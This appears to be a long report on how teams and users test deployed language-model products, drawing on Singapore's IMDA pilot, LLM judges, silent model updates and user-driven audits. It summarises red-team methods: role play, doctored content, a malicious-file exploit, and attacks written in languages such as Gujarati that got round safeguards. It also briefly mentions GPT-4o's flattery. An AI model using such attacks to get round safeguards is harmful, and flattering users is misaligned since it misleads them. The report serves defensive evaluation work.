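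Next the team chooses measures. For a job-interview tool, the testers used impact ratios, which compare how often candidates of different sexes and races pass. For Changi Airport's chatbot, they counted the questions it refused but should have answered. Familiar measures can mislead. "Faithfulness" may mean that the source supports everything in a summary, or only that the source contradicts nothing in it. A summary that calls a patient a non-smoker when the record does not mention smoking fails on the first definition and passes on the second. A general quality score can also give every fact equal weight, although a wrong polyp count may make a colonoscopy summary useless.

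### Building the test data

Finding or making realistic test data was the most common difficulty, reported for 13 of the 17 applications. Teams seldom used ready-made benchmarks, except for general risks such as toxic content. Instead, they wrote questions for the specific application, simulated unusual cases or attacked the product. Changi General Hospital had historical records, but someone had to annotate them again before software could use them for testing. Testers of an anti-money-laundering assistant took 100 ordinary queries and removed values, changed numbers and introduced logical errors.

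IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. That is enough to expose a common fault but far too few for a rare one. If a product passes all 50 prompts, its true failure rate could still be nearly 6% at the 95% confidence level. A guest article in the pilot's report said about 10,000 prompts were needed to catch a one-in-10,000 failure with 99.99% confidence, and the starter kit repeats the figure. That figure is wrong, because the chance of seeing at least one such failure in 10,000 independent prompts is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. Reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000 prompts.

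Most testers in the pilot used only a few hundred cases, so they had to choose them well. Red teaming helps because people can follow up a suspicious answer. For CheckMate, the testing firm Advai ran about 400 prompts from two public collections of attacks, then wrote 386 of its own using role play, doctored content and scam-like wording. The public prompts gave a quick first impression, but Advai needed its own to find weaknesses specific to CheckMate.

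Microsoft's red team reached a similar view after testing many more products. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (January 2025), the team advised testers to start from what a system can do and where people will use it, and warned against treating red teaming as another kind of benchmark. In one example, an attacker could upload a malicious file to exploit an outdated software component in a video-processing application, a flaw that testers would not have found by questioning the language model. The report describes selected cases and lessons but gives no failure rate for the products as a group.

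### Looking inside the product

A product can give the right answer for the wrong reason, so teams also test the intermediate steps. Changi General Hospital's application reads medical reports, extracts the main facts and recommends when the patient should have another examination. The hospital first compared the final output with an expert's answer. Its testing firm, SoftServe, then compared the extracted facts with a correct list and ran those facts through the decision tree in the medical guideline to see what recommendation should follow.

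If the final recommendation is wrong, these checks help show whether the application misread the report or misapplied the guideline. They can also expose errors that don't change the recommendation. Suppose the application reads three polyps as two, and the guideline recommends the same interval for both. This patient's appointment would be correct, but the same kind of error could lead to the wrong interval for another patient. SoftServe could run both checks with ordinary scripts, without using a language model to judge the results.

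This approach takes more work and needs access to the product's internal records. In four of the 17 cases, the testers complained that they could not trace what happened inside the application. IMDA also recommends switching off one component at a time, such as a filter, and measuring what changes. Product teams can do this whenever they like, unlike outside researchers who have only a login.

### Grading the answers

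Someone then has to decide which answers are failures. In the pilot, human reviewers graded 13 of the 17 applications and LLM judges graded 14, or the reverse (the report's text and table disagree). Experts are more reliable but slow and expensive. An LLM judge can grade thousands of answers, but it may score long answers too highly, grade the same answer differently between runs, or miss the same problems as the product it is grading. Teams usually compromise by having experts grade a sample and comparing those grades with the judge's.

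The comparison matters even when the judge seems accurate. Suppose a team's judge catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 5% of good answers. If it flags 70 of 1,000 answers from the team's product, the product seems to fail 7% of the time.

If *p* is the true failure rate, the share that the judge flags is 0.90*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*). Setting this equal to 0.07 and solving for *p* gives:

*p* = (0.07 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) ≈ 0.024

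The estimated true rate is therefore about 2.4%, a third of the judge's figure. Of the 70 flagged answers, about 21 are real failures and 49 are good. The judge also missed two or three real failures. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The correction depends heavily on the 5%. If the judge flags 4% of good answers instead, the estimate rises to 3.5%, and if it flags 6%, the estimate falls to 1.2%. Suppose the team got its 5% from 200 answers that doctors had labelled good, ten of which the judge flagged. The true share of good answers flagged could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.5% to 9%, which puts the product's failure rate anywhere from zero to about 5%. If a product rarely fails, its team needs a very large labelled sample, or a judge that hardly ever flags a good answer, before it can report a failure rate with any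 confidence.

The formula also does not identify which answers were bad. For a serious harm, people should read all 70 flagged answers, which takes an afternoon. The failures that the judge passed are harder to find because there are only two or three among 930 answers. A reviewer who reads 100 of the 930 at random will find none about three times in four. Writing new cases that resemble the failures already found may be more productive.

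### Deciding whether to release

IMDA advises teams to set a pass mark before seeing the results, so that nobody can lower it to suit the product. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, uses 1,600 prompts and a default pass mark of 95% safe answers. If no figure is obvious, a team can require the product to do at least as well as its previous version, the underlying model without the team's changes, or the people who did the job before.

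An average score can hide severe harm. A medical chatbot that answers 99% of questions safely may still, in the other 1%, tell people with emergencies that they don't need urgent care. IMDA therefore recommends "hard gates", meaning failures that block release whatever the overall score. For illegal content and topics such as self-harm, it wants no failures on the benchmark. It recognises that a product may pass and still fail in rare cases, a caveat that matters because many of these benchmarks are short.

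IMDA allows a team to change the pass mark after testing if it records its evidence. This is reasonable when a reviewer finds that outputs marked as failures were harmless, or that the judge was faulty. But a manager with a launch date could also use the rule to justify lowering the standard, so someone else should approve the change.

### Testing again after a change

A passing result applies only to the product as tested. IMDA tells teams to repeat their tests after significant changes, such as a new model, new instructions or a connection to another system. It also suggests smaller scheduled checks between changes, and new test questions whenever users raise a subject the old ones missed.

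*RADE* (2026), a framework for safer systems built on language models, recommends testing each update with two sets of requests: a fixed set, so that the team can compare versions, and a fresh set that reflects new conditions. It also proposes that the team record what the product did with each request in the fixed set, such as answering, refusing or passing the case to a person, and then calculate the share of requests for which the old and new versions took different actions.

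Comparing the old and new versions conversation by conversation can reveal changes that totals conceal. Suppose a hospital has 500 test conversations, and each version sends the patient to urgent care in 60 of them. The totals match, but 15 patients whom the old version sent to urgent care are no longer sent, and 15 others now are. The advice has therefore changed in 30 of the 500 conversations, or 6%, and a nurse can read those 30. Some of the changes may be improvements. Running the old version twice would show how much of the 6% is ordinary variation. This comparison misses other changes within an answer, such as a new and wrong dose, so the team still has to grade the content.

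### Tools and people

Much of the software is free. Moonshot, which the AI Verify Foundation maintains, runs benchmarks and red-teaming tests. According to the foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*, a tester connects Moonshot to the product, picks a set of tests such as data disclosure, supplies an LLM judge, chooses the number of prompts and gets a grade from A to E. The grade is an average, so a team with hard gates also has to read the detailed results. Microsoft's PyRIT automates attacks, including ones over several turns of conversation. Inspect, from Britain's AI Security Institute, is a framework for writing and running evaluations. Whichever tool it uses, a team that wants to test against its own documents and procedures will probably have to write the questions itself.

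The starter kit has grown since the pilot. A 2025 consultation draft covered four risks: false statements, undesirable content, data disclosure and attacks through prompts. Version 1.0, published in January 2026 after comments from more than 60 companies, added a fifth risk, bias in decision making. The kit remains voluntary and applies mainly to products that produce text. IMDA was still developing its own benchmarks for Singapore and South-East Asia when it published the kit. AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* lists a separate framework for AI agents, which the government updated with case studies in May 2026.

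The people are harder to get than the software. A reasonable division of the work looks like this, although in a small team one person may do several of these jobs:

| Role | Work |
|---|---|
| Product owner | Defines the intended use, decides which harms matter, pays for the tests and has faults fixed |
| Subject expert | Writes correct answers, judges how serious a failure is and checks the LLM judge |
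| Red teamer | Looks for ways to make the product fail that the fixed questions miss |
| Independent reviewer | Checks that the tests were suitable and that nobody has hidden or excused the failures |
| Person with power to stop release | Compares the results with the pass mark and can delay or withdraw the product |

In the pilot, subject experts helped to choose risks and measures, label data, check the judges and interpret results. The organisers found that people underestimated how much the experts would have to do.

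An independent reviewer needs to examine how the team worked as well as the scores. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed such a review in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. It begins with a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage. The reviewer then interviews those people, from managers to users, and rates the team's methods and results against good practice. The researchers tried the review on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and six outside experts commented on the design. The review found problems specific to each system, but two trials cannot show that products reviewed this way cause less harm.

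The last role in the table is the easiest to leave out. *Why AI safety has to live wherever AI is deployed* proposes that even a product reaching fewer than a thousand people a week should have a part-time owner who can halt it. A product reaching more than a million should have an owner, a validator and internal auditors, all independent of one another. These thresholds are the author's own suggestion, and reach is a crude guide to danger. A triage tool for 900 patients a week can do more harm than a recipe finder for a million people.

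Companies do withdraw products. In a 2026 survey by the communications company Sinch, cited in the essay, 74% of organisations running AI agents for customer communication had shut one down or rolled it back, rising to 81% among those with the most mature oversight. The author infers that better oversight reveals more failures. That may be right, but organisations with mature oversight may also run more agents, or riskier ones, and so have more to withdraw.

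### When the testers are not supposed to win

A team with the right roles can still test too late. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who worked in or close to red teaming. In 11 accounts, red teaming began only after the software had been built, and in four it came just before release. By then a serious finding meant expensive changes and a late launch.

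Some managers responded by discouraging the testers. One red teamer said that on the fifth day of a test his boss hinted that the defenders should win, to avoid trouble later. Another team found it could get into the systems behind a weather-forecasting product and pause its sensors. The defenders could not fix the flaw, and managers ordered the attacks to stop.

Red teams were also small and junior. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Some testers worked mainly from lists of banned words, so they could check whether a product would satisfy a regulator but learned little about other harms. An engineer at an online retailer said her company aimed to be the second least compliant in the industry because it did not want to be the least.

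The group was small and was recruited partly through participants' contacts. More than half had under a year's experience, and several worked in universities. The study shows how a company can have a red team, a test plan and a report and still learn very little, but not how common these problems are, in China or elsewhere. The researchers recommend starting red teaming earlier, when faults are cheaper to fix.

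They also found that testers rarely consulted users. Some tried to imagine a user's point of view, but gave vague answers when asked whom they were protecting. The psychologists who helped to design a therapy chatbot knew more about therapy than about how people would react to getting it from a machine, and users found the chatbot's standard questionnaires confusing or too long.

### Small teams and trusted suppliers

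One objection is that many product teams cannot do this work. In the Singapore pilot, AI Verify Foundation found that many tests took the deployer and the testing firm a combined 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, and a few took hundreds of hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, 50 to 100 hours would cost $5,000 to $10,000 for one round of testing by specialists, with no retests. A bank could easily afford this, but a three-person company might have spent less than that on building the product.

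Product teams can reduce the cost of testing. IMDA suggests running a subset of a benchmark, or running the full set once and repeating only the borderline cases. A company that sells one product to 50 clinics can test the common parts once and leave each clinic to check its own data and procedures. The team can also limit what the product does, since a chatbot that gives opening hours and books appointments needs far less testing than one that discusses symptoms. If a clinic cannot afford to test a chatbot's medical advice, it probably should not offer that advice.

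The shortage of skilled people is harder to judge. The factory gate essay argues that the real shortage is of paid jobs, and notes that MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, accepts only 4% to 7% of applicants. But a low acceptance rate shows that many people want the work, not that those rejected could do it. The essay also cites a 2025 survey in which about half of AI governance professionals worked in legal, privacy, ethics or compliance departments. Such people can write a good testing policy, but many would struggle to check whether an LLM judge's scores are accurate.

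A team should trust its supplier's tests to some extent. IMDA treats a developer's results as evidence of how likely a problem is, and it would be wasteful for every hospital to test whether the same model knows basic pharmacology. But those results cover the model before the team changed it. Further training can weaken a model's safeguards, and new instructions or documents can introduce faults.

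Faults can also arise between components that each work as intended. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives the invented example of a company's mental health chatbot. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and a separate service classifies the combination as a mental health crisis. The chatbot gives a therapeutic reply, and the company receives a formal report on the employee, who was only having a bad afternoon. Each component's maker can see only its own part. A test of the whole product would reveal the fault, though the product team might need the suppliers' help to locate it.

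### Which model is the product using?

Even a team that retests carefully may not know when its supplier has changed something. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, an audit presented at ICML in 2026, examined the public documents of seven developers and six companies that host models. None of the 13 gave enough information for a customer to match a published safety evaluation to the system it was using. The researchers also ran four small experiments and found that a model's behaviour could vary with the language of the request, the service supplying the model and the date.

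Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, looked at nine developers and seven hosts and broke the problem into parts. A silent update, in their sense, is an undisclosed change that affects how a system behaves for users. The change may be to the model, but it may also be to a filter, to hidden instructions or to the rule that decides which model handles a request. The developers disclosed a good deal, but not what a customer would need in order to check:

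| What the developer made public | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Dated or numbered versions | 9 |
| Safety results in figures | 7 |
| Version names that customers can fix their product to | 5 |
| Which version a general name currently refers to | 2 |
| The exact version that it evaluated | 1 |
| A way for outsiders to confirm that they are using the evaluated system | 0 |

Anthropic was the only developer that named the version it had evaluated, though some of its results came from other internal versions. When a product uses a general model name, the model behind that name can change. Over 19 months, DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten successive releases. It documented them, but a team that tested once and never read the release notes would have been relying on results for a model it no longer used.

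A hospital may get different behaviour from the same OpenAI model depending on where it buys access, because Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own service does not. Tests should therefore go through the service that patients will use.

Both studies relied mainly on what companies disclose. In Abraham and Bucknall's, one person did the scoring and a co-author then checked the evidence. Neither study showed that any developer had secretly replaced a model it had evaluated, and a customer with a large contract may get information that the public does not. Still, a product team has to prepare for unannounced changes.

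A product team can protect itself against many of the changes a supplier makes. Where the supplier allows it, the team can keep its product on a dated version of the model and move to a new one only after testing. It can also run a few dozen standard questions every day and investigate when the answers shift. That might catch a new filter or a change in routing, which can happen even when the version name stays the same. The supplier's terms could restrict this testing, because six of the nine developers limit benchmarking or competing uses. A hospital that tests its own chatbot is an unlikely target, but Cohere's terms prohibit use "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes", and a cautious lawyer might want permission first.

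A product team can use daily questions to detect changes in behaviour, but it needs the supplier's help to prove that the model is the one the developer evaluated. Replicate, one of the hosts in the study, identifies each deployment by a code calculated from its contents, so a customer who records the code can later confirm that the deployment is identical. Suppliers could therefore offer such a check, at least for deployments they host in a fixed form. A large hospital group might be able to insist on it in a contract, but a small company would have to accept what its supplier offers.

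## The case for testing by users, and the tools it needs

Product teams know what their product is for, but they don't know everyone who will use it. Users know their own language, work and weaknesses, so they can recognise some bad answers that a professional tester would accept. Together they also see far more of a product's behaviour than any test team can. Another argument is that, in fairness, people whom a system can harm should have a say in judging it.

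*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of what a team can miss. One company spent many months looking for racial and gender bias in software that captions pictures. After launch, users complained about faults that nobody had looked for, such as captions that called mosques and synagogues "churches".

A company can hire people with the missing knowledge, but only if it realises that the knowledge is missing. For *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people at nine technology companies who had involved users in testing. One, who worked on language software, said that nobody on the development team spoke the language it was working on or knew its idioms. Another team had invented characters, including Black artists, to stand in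 for its users. It gave up on this because the characters reflected only what the mostly white people who invented them already believed.

### Rare failures and large numbers

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in every 100,000 conversations. A test of 10,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of including at least one such answer (1 − 0.99999^10,000 ≈ 0.095). A million real conversations would include ten on average.

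Those ten failures are useful evidence only if somebody notices and reports them. If reviewers catch every failure in the test, they will catch 0.1 on average. Users with a million conversations would match that if they reported one failure in 100. With 100 million conversations, the same reporting rate would produce about ten reports, so the team behind a popular product can learn a lot even if users rarely report failures.

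One in 100,000 is also an average, and failures tend to cluster. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is in Gujarati, the chatbot gives a dangerous answer in a tenth of those, and it never fails in any other language. The overall rate is still one in 100,000, and a general test of 10,000 conversations would include about one in Gujarati. But a Gujarati speaker who tried 20 questions would have an 88% chance of finding the fault. A few well-chosen users can therefore be more likely to find such a fault than a very large general test, and they can do it before launch.

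The timing matters because ten failures in a million real conversations mean ten people received a dangerous answer. Relying on users to find failures may be tolerable for a film guide that reveals endings, but it is a bad way to learn that a hospital chatbot tells people with chest pain to rest. Product teams should use reports from the public to find what earlier tests missed, not as a reason to test less before launch.

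### A right to object

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, make the argument about fairness by comparing AI companies to governments. Most work on "democratic" AI asks the public, while a developer is still building a model, what rules it should follow. Dai and colleagues think this leaves out half of democracy, which is people's ability to object to what a government does once it is in power and to withdraw consent. By the same reasoning, people who live with an AI system should be able to raise problems together after launch and have some effect on what happens next.

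The comparison is loose, since someone who dislikes a chatbot can often switch to another, which is much easier than changing governments. It works better for people who had no choice, such as a patient whose hospital picked the chatbot or a loan applicant whose bank uses an algorithm. Even then, it supports a right to complain and get a response, but does not show that users are good at finding faults or have a duty to look for them.

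The value of a right to complain depends on what the company must do with the complaint. Dai and colleagues adapt a scale from earlier work on democratic control of AI. At level 0, reports have no effect, as with a feedback button whose results nobody reads. At level 1, the company accepts reports but need not change anything. At level 2, certain results lead to a set response by default, such as withdrawing an update.

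### How Twitter's users tested its photo cropping

Shen and colleagues call it "everyday algorithm auditing" when people notice, investigate and try to explain a system's harmful behaviour while using it. Their best-known example, which predates today's chatbots, concerns how Twitter used to crop large photos to fit its previews. A neural network chose the part that people were most likely to look at.

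In September 2020 Colin Madland, a doctoral student, posted a screenshot of a video call to show that Zoom had failed to recognise a Black colleague's face. Twitter's preview showed only Madland, who has lighter skin. He swapped the two faces and got the same result. Other users then ran their own tests. One made a long image with the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. Somebody suggested that McConnell's red tie was the reason, so the tester swapped the ties, but the preview still showed McConnell. Others varied the background and the contrast, and a few tried cartoon characters and dogs.

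Twitter said it had tested the software for bias before using it. It apologised, and in May 2021 it stopped using the algorithm to crop photos. It also released the code and held a competition for outsiders to find other biases in it.

Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023), in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, collected 11,323 tweets about the cropping from 10,160 people, fewer than 6% of whom posted more than once. The researchers labelled a sample by hand and trained software to sort the rest. About 69% of the tweets were mainly emotional reactions, 10% (roughly 1,100) offered evidence and 6% proposed an explanation. The crowd mainly made the problem hard to ignore, which Li and colleagues think mattered as much as the testing, because it brought in journalists and put pressure on the company.

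But attention is a poor guide to which faults matter. In January 2019, more than a year before Madland's post, another user complained that the same software had cut off the heads of two women in a photo and kept those of two men. This user had about as many followers as Madland, but few people joined in and Twitter changed nothing. Shen and colleagues consider several explanations, including greater public attention to racism in 2020, but don't settle on one.

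Publicity is also a poor guide to which complaints are true. Many small businesses accused the review site Yelp of hiding good reviews of companies that refused to buy advertising. The accusation led to years of publicity and many lawsuits, but nobody proved it. Users of Booking.com found that a hotel given the lowest mark in every category still scored 2.5 out of 10. Anyone could check this, but it got little publicity. The company eventually lowered the minimum to 1.

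Shen and colleagues identified 15 cases, starting with ones they already knew and then searching news and social media. Their list leaves out complaints that nobody noticed, so it cannot show how often users' complaints succeed. Dai and colleagues add that social media favours faults that affect many people and make funny or shocking posts, as GPT-4o's flattery did in 2025. A chatbot that gives slightly wrong doses to people with kidney disease would be much more dangerous, but posts about it would be much less entertaining.

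### WeAudit: a method for ordinary users

Users can test more systematically with a tool designed for it. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a website where people without technical training could look for harmful bias in the image generator Stable Diffusion. A user types two prompts and sees both sets of pictures side by side. The site keeps a history of earlier prompts, offers examples from expert audits and shows which subjects other users have neglected. To file a report, the user describes what they saw, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what the pictures would look like without the fault.

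The researchers tried the site with 45 students at an American university, who had a ten-minute introduction and then tested the generator for 40 minutes. The students filed 164 reports, 74% of which compared the results of different prompts. One student saw nothing wrong with the pictures of "Pakistani people" until comparing them with the pictures of "Indian people", which were of much better quality. The student called this unfair to "people like me who come from Pakistan" in the report.

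For the next three weeks, the students could choose to keep using the site's discussion forum. Seventeen did, and posted 62 comments on 43 reports. Seven of the nine most active commenters had filed only one or two reports, so counting only reports would overlook some of the most willing volunteers.

About 69% of the students' labels for affected groups were race or gender, even though the site pointed out neglected subjects. Students who viewed more of the expert examples also filed more reports per prompt (a correlation of 0.77), but many of these reports were close variations on the examples. The correlation may partly reflect keener students doing more of both. A company that uses examples to get people started will probably get more reports but fewer unexpected findings.

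The researchers then asked 84 online workers to check the reports. On average, about 80% of the checkers said they could understand why the reporter considered the pictures harmful. In a few cases, every member of the research team understood the harm but most of the checkers did not. The researchers suspect that these reports came from people in minorities that had few members among the checkers. A company that discarded every report most checkers rejected could lose the knowledge it had asked users to provide.

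Ten people who evaluate generative AI for companies read a selection of the reports, and all found them useful. Several liked the question about who would be harmed, because they had never learned this from ratings alone. They also valued comments in which other users expressed surprise. One said that surprise showed how people would react if the fault reached Twitter and the press, so developers could fix it before then. Deng and colleagues were uneasy about this, since the fault that embarrasses a company is not necessarily the one that does the most harm.

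This is good evidence that ordinary people can write reports that professionals understand, but weaker evidence that the site helps people find faults, since no comparison group tested the generator without it and nobody fixed anything as a result. The professionals were also reading about someone else's product and imagining how they would use such reports at work. The students were testing a model with no particular use in mind, and one found it hard to say who would be harmed without knowing where the pictures would appear. Testing a finished product would mostly avoid that difficulty.

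The students spent only about 30 hours in total gathering the reports, or 11 minutes per report. Reading the reports takes longer than one might expect from that figure, because dozens were hard to interpret. Paying for them fairly is also difficult. Students tried an average of five sets of prompts for every report, and some who filed few reports wrote ones that the professionals found especially valuable. A company that paid only for reports would pay nothing for a careful search that found no fault, and would encourage people to report trivial faults.

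### Weval: turning expertise into a test

Unlike a report of a single failure, a test can be run again whenever the model changes. The Collective Intelligence Project built Weval, a free platform where people with relevant experience can write such tests. The project's *Why You Should Care About AI Evaluations* gives the invented example of Dr Sharma, a family doctor in Mumbai, whose patient is a well-nourished, middle-aged woman with joint pain, fatigue and slight hair loss. A chatbot suggests malnutrition and infections caused by poor sanitation, but overlooks the autoimmune diseases that a doctor would consider in a woman of that age.

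On Weval, Dr Sharma would describe the case and say what a good answer must contain. The platform would give the case to several popular models and add the results to a public library. She could also write the case twice, once with the patient in Mumbai and once in London, and require every answer to mention autoimmune disease. If a model passed only the London version, she would have evidence that it was relying on a stereotype.

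This approach suits faults that an expert can describe in advance. It is much less useful for faults nobody has thought of, which are the main reason to involve the public. One doctor can also be wrong about what a good answer contains, so other doctors should review the test before anyone relies on it. Weval tests only models, so somebody would still have to test the chatbot in Dr Sharma's clinic. The Collective Intelligence Project hopes that hundreds of such tests will reveal gaps that companies cannot dismiss as isolated cases, but its description of the platform gives no example of a company changing a model in response.

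### Public red teaming

Public red-teaming events recruit outsiders to attack an AI system for a limited time. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three held in 2024 with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises AI evaluations. The first was part of the NIST pilot that included the meal planner. Any adult living in the United States could join online, and 457 people enrolled. They competed to draw out as many rule-breaking answers as possible.

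The second event took place in October at CAMLIS, a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. The organisers chose its red teamers from the 30 highest scorers in the first event. Four organisations submitted products or models for testing. Participants attacked them and judged whether NIST's list of risks from generative AI was a useful guide. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which relies on reporting by WIRED, participants found 139 new ways round the systems' safeguards. Some attacks worked because the testers wrote in languages such as Marathi, Telugu and Gujarati. Participants also found some of NIST's categories too vague to apply.

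The report on that event was not published. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials had held it back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, and NIST declined to comment. In September 2025 a participant wrote in *unofficial publication* (2025) that the report was still unpublished. The companies' representatives had attended the event and could learn from it directly, but their customers and competitors could not. In November 2025 NIST published a separate report on its wider pilot. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), covers seven applications from five organisations.

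Participants in the third event, run with Singapore's IMDA, looked for cultural bias in nine countries and their languages. The results gave the organisers material for new benchmarks. That is probably the most useful thing a few days of testing can produce, because a team can use the questions for years.

Kennedy and colleagues conclude that public testing events work and that most countries could copy them. They include people from Humane Intelligence and IMDA, so they are judging their own events, and their short paper gives no figures for what the testers found. They make a good point that small companies could use a public event to get testing they could not afford alone.

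These events also involve ordinary users less than the word "public" suggests. People qualified for the Arlington event by scoring well at breaking systems. That is a sensible way to pick attackers, but it favours people with time and technical confidence over, say, an elderly patient who misreads a chatbot's advice. For *Red Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) attended three public events and interviewed 26 people. They ask, "Is the public an object being secured, or a resource being used?" They propose involving the public in more than attacks on systems that companies have already built.

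People can also do this work alone. Indicator, an online publication, has a beginners' guide by the founder of a Google red team. The tester decides which harms to look for, invents characters who might cause or suffer them, prepares a set of prompts and explores. They then group the successful attacks into types and refine the best ones. The guide warns that a company may remove anyone who tests its product without permission, so someone who depends on that product for work takes a risk that an invited tester does not.

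### Pooling reports from many users

It can be hard to tell whether a single complaint reflects a misunderstanding, a one-off bad answer or a serious fault. Dai and colleagues propose "aggregated individual reporting", in which people report bad experiences with a particular system and an administrator looks for patterns over time. To their knowledge, no public scheme of this kind was in mainstream use for AI in mid-2025. Existing incident databases mostly collect news stories about many different systems, and these stories seldom contain enough detail to evaluate any one system.

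Their model is the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, or VAERS. A similar scheme for a hospital chatbot might look like this:

| Part of the scheme | Vaccines (VAERS) | Hospital chatbot (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator | Two federal health agencies, the CDC and FDA | The hospital |
| Who reports | People who had the vaccine | Patients, relatives and staff |
| What a report contains | Brand, batch, reaction and details such as age and sex | The conversation, the date and what went wrong |
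| How the administrator pools reports | Counts each reaction for each vaccine | Counts each type of failure by week, language and product version |
| Threshold for action | More reports of a reaction than expected | More reports of a failure than in a normal week |
| First response | Further research and a warning to those concerned | Staff read the conversations, repeat the test and restrict the product if necessary |

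Crossing the threshold starts an investigation but does not prove that the product caused the harm. Pooling reports can also show who is at risk. When doctors first noticed heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, they described it as a general problem. Researchers later broke down the VAERS reports by age and sex and found the risk concentrated in younger men. Dai and colleagues think that doing this from the start would have identified the group sooner.

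Complaints need to be analysed for patterns as well as collected. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint it receives to the bank concerned, which has to respond. This may help the person who complained, but the bureau does not itself analyse the complaints together. Outside researchers have done so and found patterns.

Chatbots are harder to monitor than vaccines. Many hosted models change over time, while a batch of vaccine stays the same. "Bad advice" is also harder to define than a diagnosis such as heart inflammation. Health agencies can estimate how many people would have fallen ill without the vaccine, but nobody has a comparable figure for bad advice. But a chatbot's user can attach the whole conversation to a report, and the hospital can put the same question to the product again, which is impossible with a vaccination.

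Here is how a threshold might work. Suppose a hospital normally receives four reports a week that its chatbot treated an urgent problem as minor. The week after an update, it receives 11. If reports arrive independently at the usual rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of 11 or more in a week is:

P(X ≥ 11) = 1 − Σ (e^−4 · 4^k / k!), summed from k = 0 to 10, ≈ 0.003

A rise this large would happen by chance in about one week in 350, so the hospital should investigate. It finds that six of the 11 reports came from conversations in Spanish, which make up a tenth of all conversations. It would normally expect 0.4 reports from those conversations and 3.6 from the rest. The other five reports are unremarkable, but the update has probably made the chatbot worse in Spanish. Staff can check by asking the old and new versions the same questions in both languages.

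The hospital also has to allow for how often it checks the reports. With a threshold of 11 reports a week, it has about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If it tracks 50 types of failure this way, each with the same baseline, it will get a false alarm about every seven weeks. In a separate paper, Dai and others propose a statistical test that lets an administrator check reports as they arrive while keeping the overall chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit.

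Better statistics cannot fix everything, because the people who report failures are not a random sample of those harmed. Suppose the hospital put up posters about the reporting scheme in the same week as the update, and the posters alone doubled the number of reports. The hospital would then receive 11 or more reports in nearly one week in five, even if the chatbot had not changed. Differences in reporting rates between groups are a bigger problem because they can persist. If one group suffers 100 failures and reports 5% of them, while another suffers 300 and reports 1%, the hospital gets five reports from the first group and three from the second, so the group that suffered more looks safer.

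Dai's statistical test deals with this by using an assumed limit on how much reporting rates can differ, but somebody has to choose that limit. The hospital could estimate it by reading a random sample of conversations from each group and comparing the failures it finds with the reports. It would need the sample anyway to guard against people who submit false reports to damage a product, as happens with online reviews.

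Who runs the scheme affects what it can discover and what it can change. A developer knows when it updated the model and can reverse the update, but can also keep quiet about what it learned. A hospital can tell its staff to stop using a product and demand a fix. An independent group can go to the press or to court, but it may run out of money, and it usually can't work out a failure rate because it doesn't know how many people used the product. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, collected reports of YouTube recommendations that people regretted watching, and found that the problem was worst for people who did not speak English. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed its software in response. UberCheats, a browser extension that Dai and colleagues mention as a well-regarded audit tool, no longer exists.

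For a product with many users, it is probably best for the company to run the scheme and give an outside body the reports and the number of conversations, so that neither depends entirely on the other's account.

### What companies do with users' findings

The practitioners whom Deng and colleagues interviewed in 2023 wanted users to help them find problems they might miss themselves. They also wanted to know how a fault felt to the people it affected, which their software for measuring bias could not show them. Five also wanted evidence that would help them persuade others. One said that graphs from data scientists rarely worried the managers responsible for a product, but users' complaints did.

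Involving users in testing takes several kinds of work, starting with recruitment. One team tried to list every combination of identities it should include and "got lost". Half of the interviewees relied on personal contacts or earlier users, so they struggled to reach communities where they had none. For example, an American company with few Asian employees had trouble finding people from Japan and Korea to check how its software labelled a stretch of sea whose name the two countries dispute.

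Somebody then has to sort the reports. A company doing ordinary labelling work can discard an answer that disagrees with all the others, but in a search for harm, the person who gave that answer may be the only one who recognised the harm. The interviewees had no efficient way to read thousands of written explanations, and their managers wanted numbers. When one interviewee offered "a complex story" instead of a percentage, a product manager called it distracting and counterproductive. An LLM judge could now group similar reports, but a person from the affected community should read the unusual ones.

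Verification is a separate job. The verifier repeats the conversation, checks whether the fault also appears with other wordings, and asks someone with the right knowledge how serious it is. This means a clinician for a medical chatbot, or a native speaker for a complaint about an idiom, even if many other people found the answer acceptable.

Finally, somebody needs the authority to act. Eight of the 12 interviewees said that companies prioritized some users over others. One said that the business team would put researchers at a major institute ahead of a single user at a community college, and that it was "all about [the] yelling power of the users". Another said it was hard to start testing with a new community because data scientists wanted large amounts of evidence before they would approve the tests, and there was little evidence because nobody had treated that community as users.

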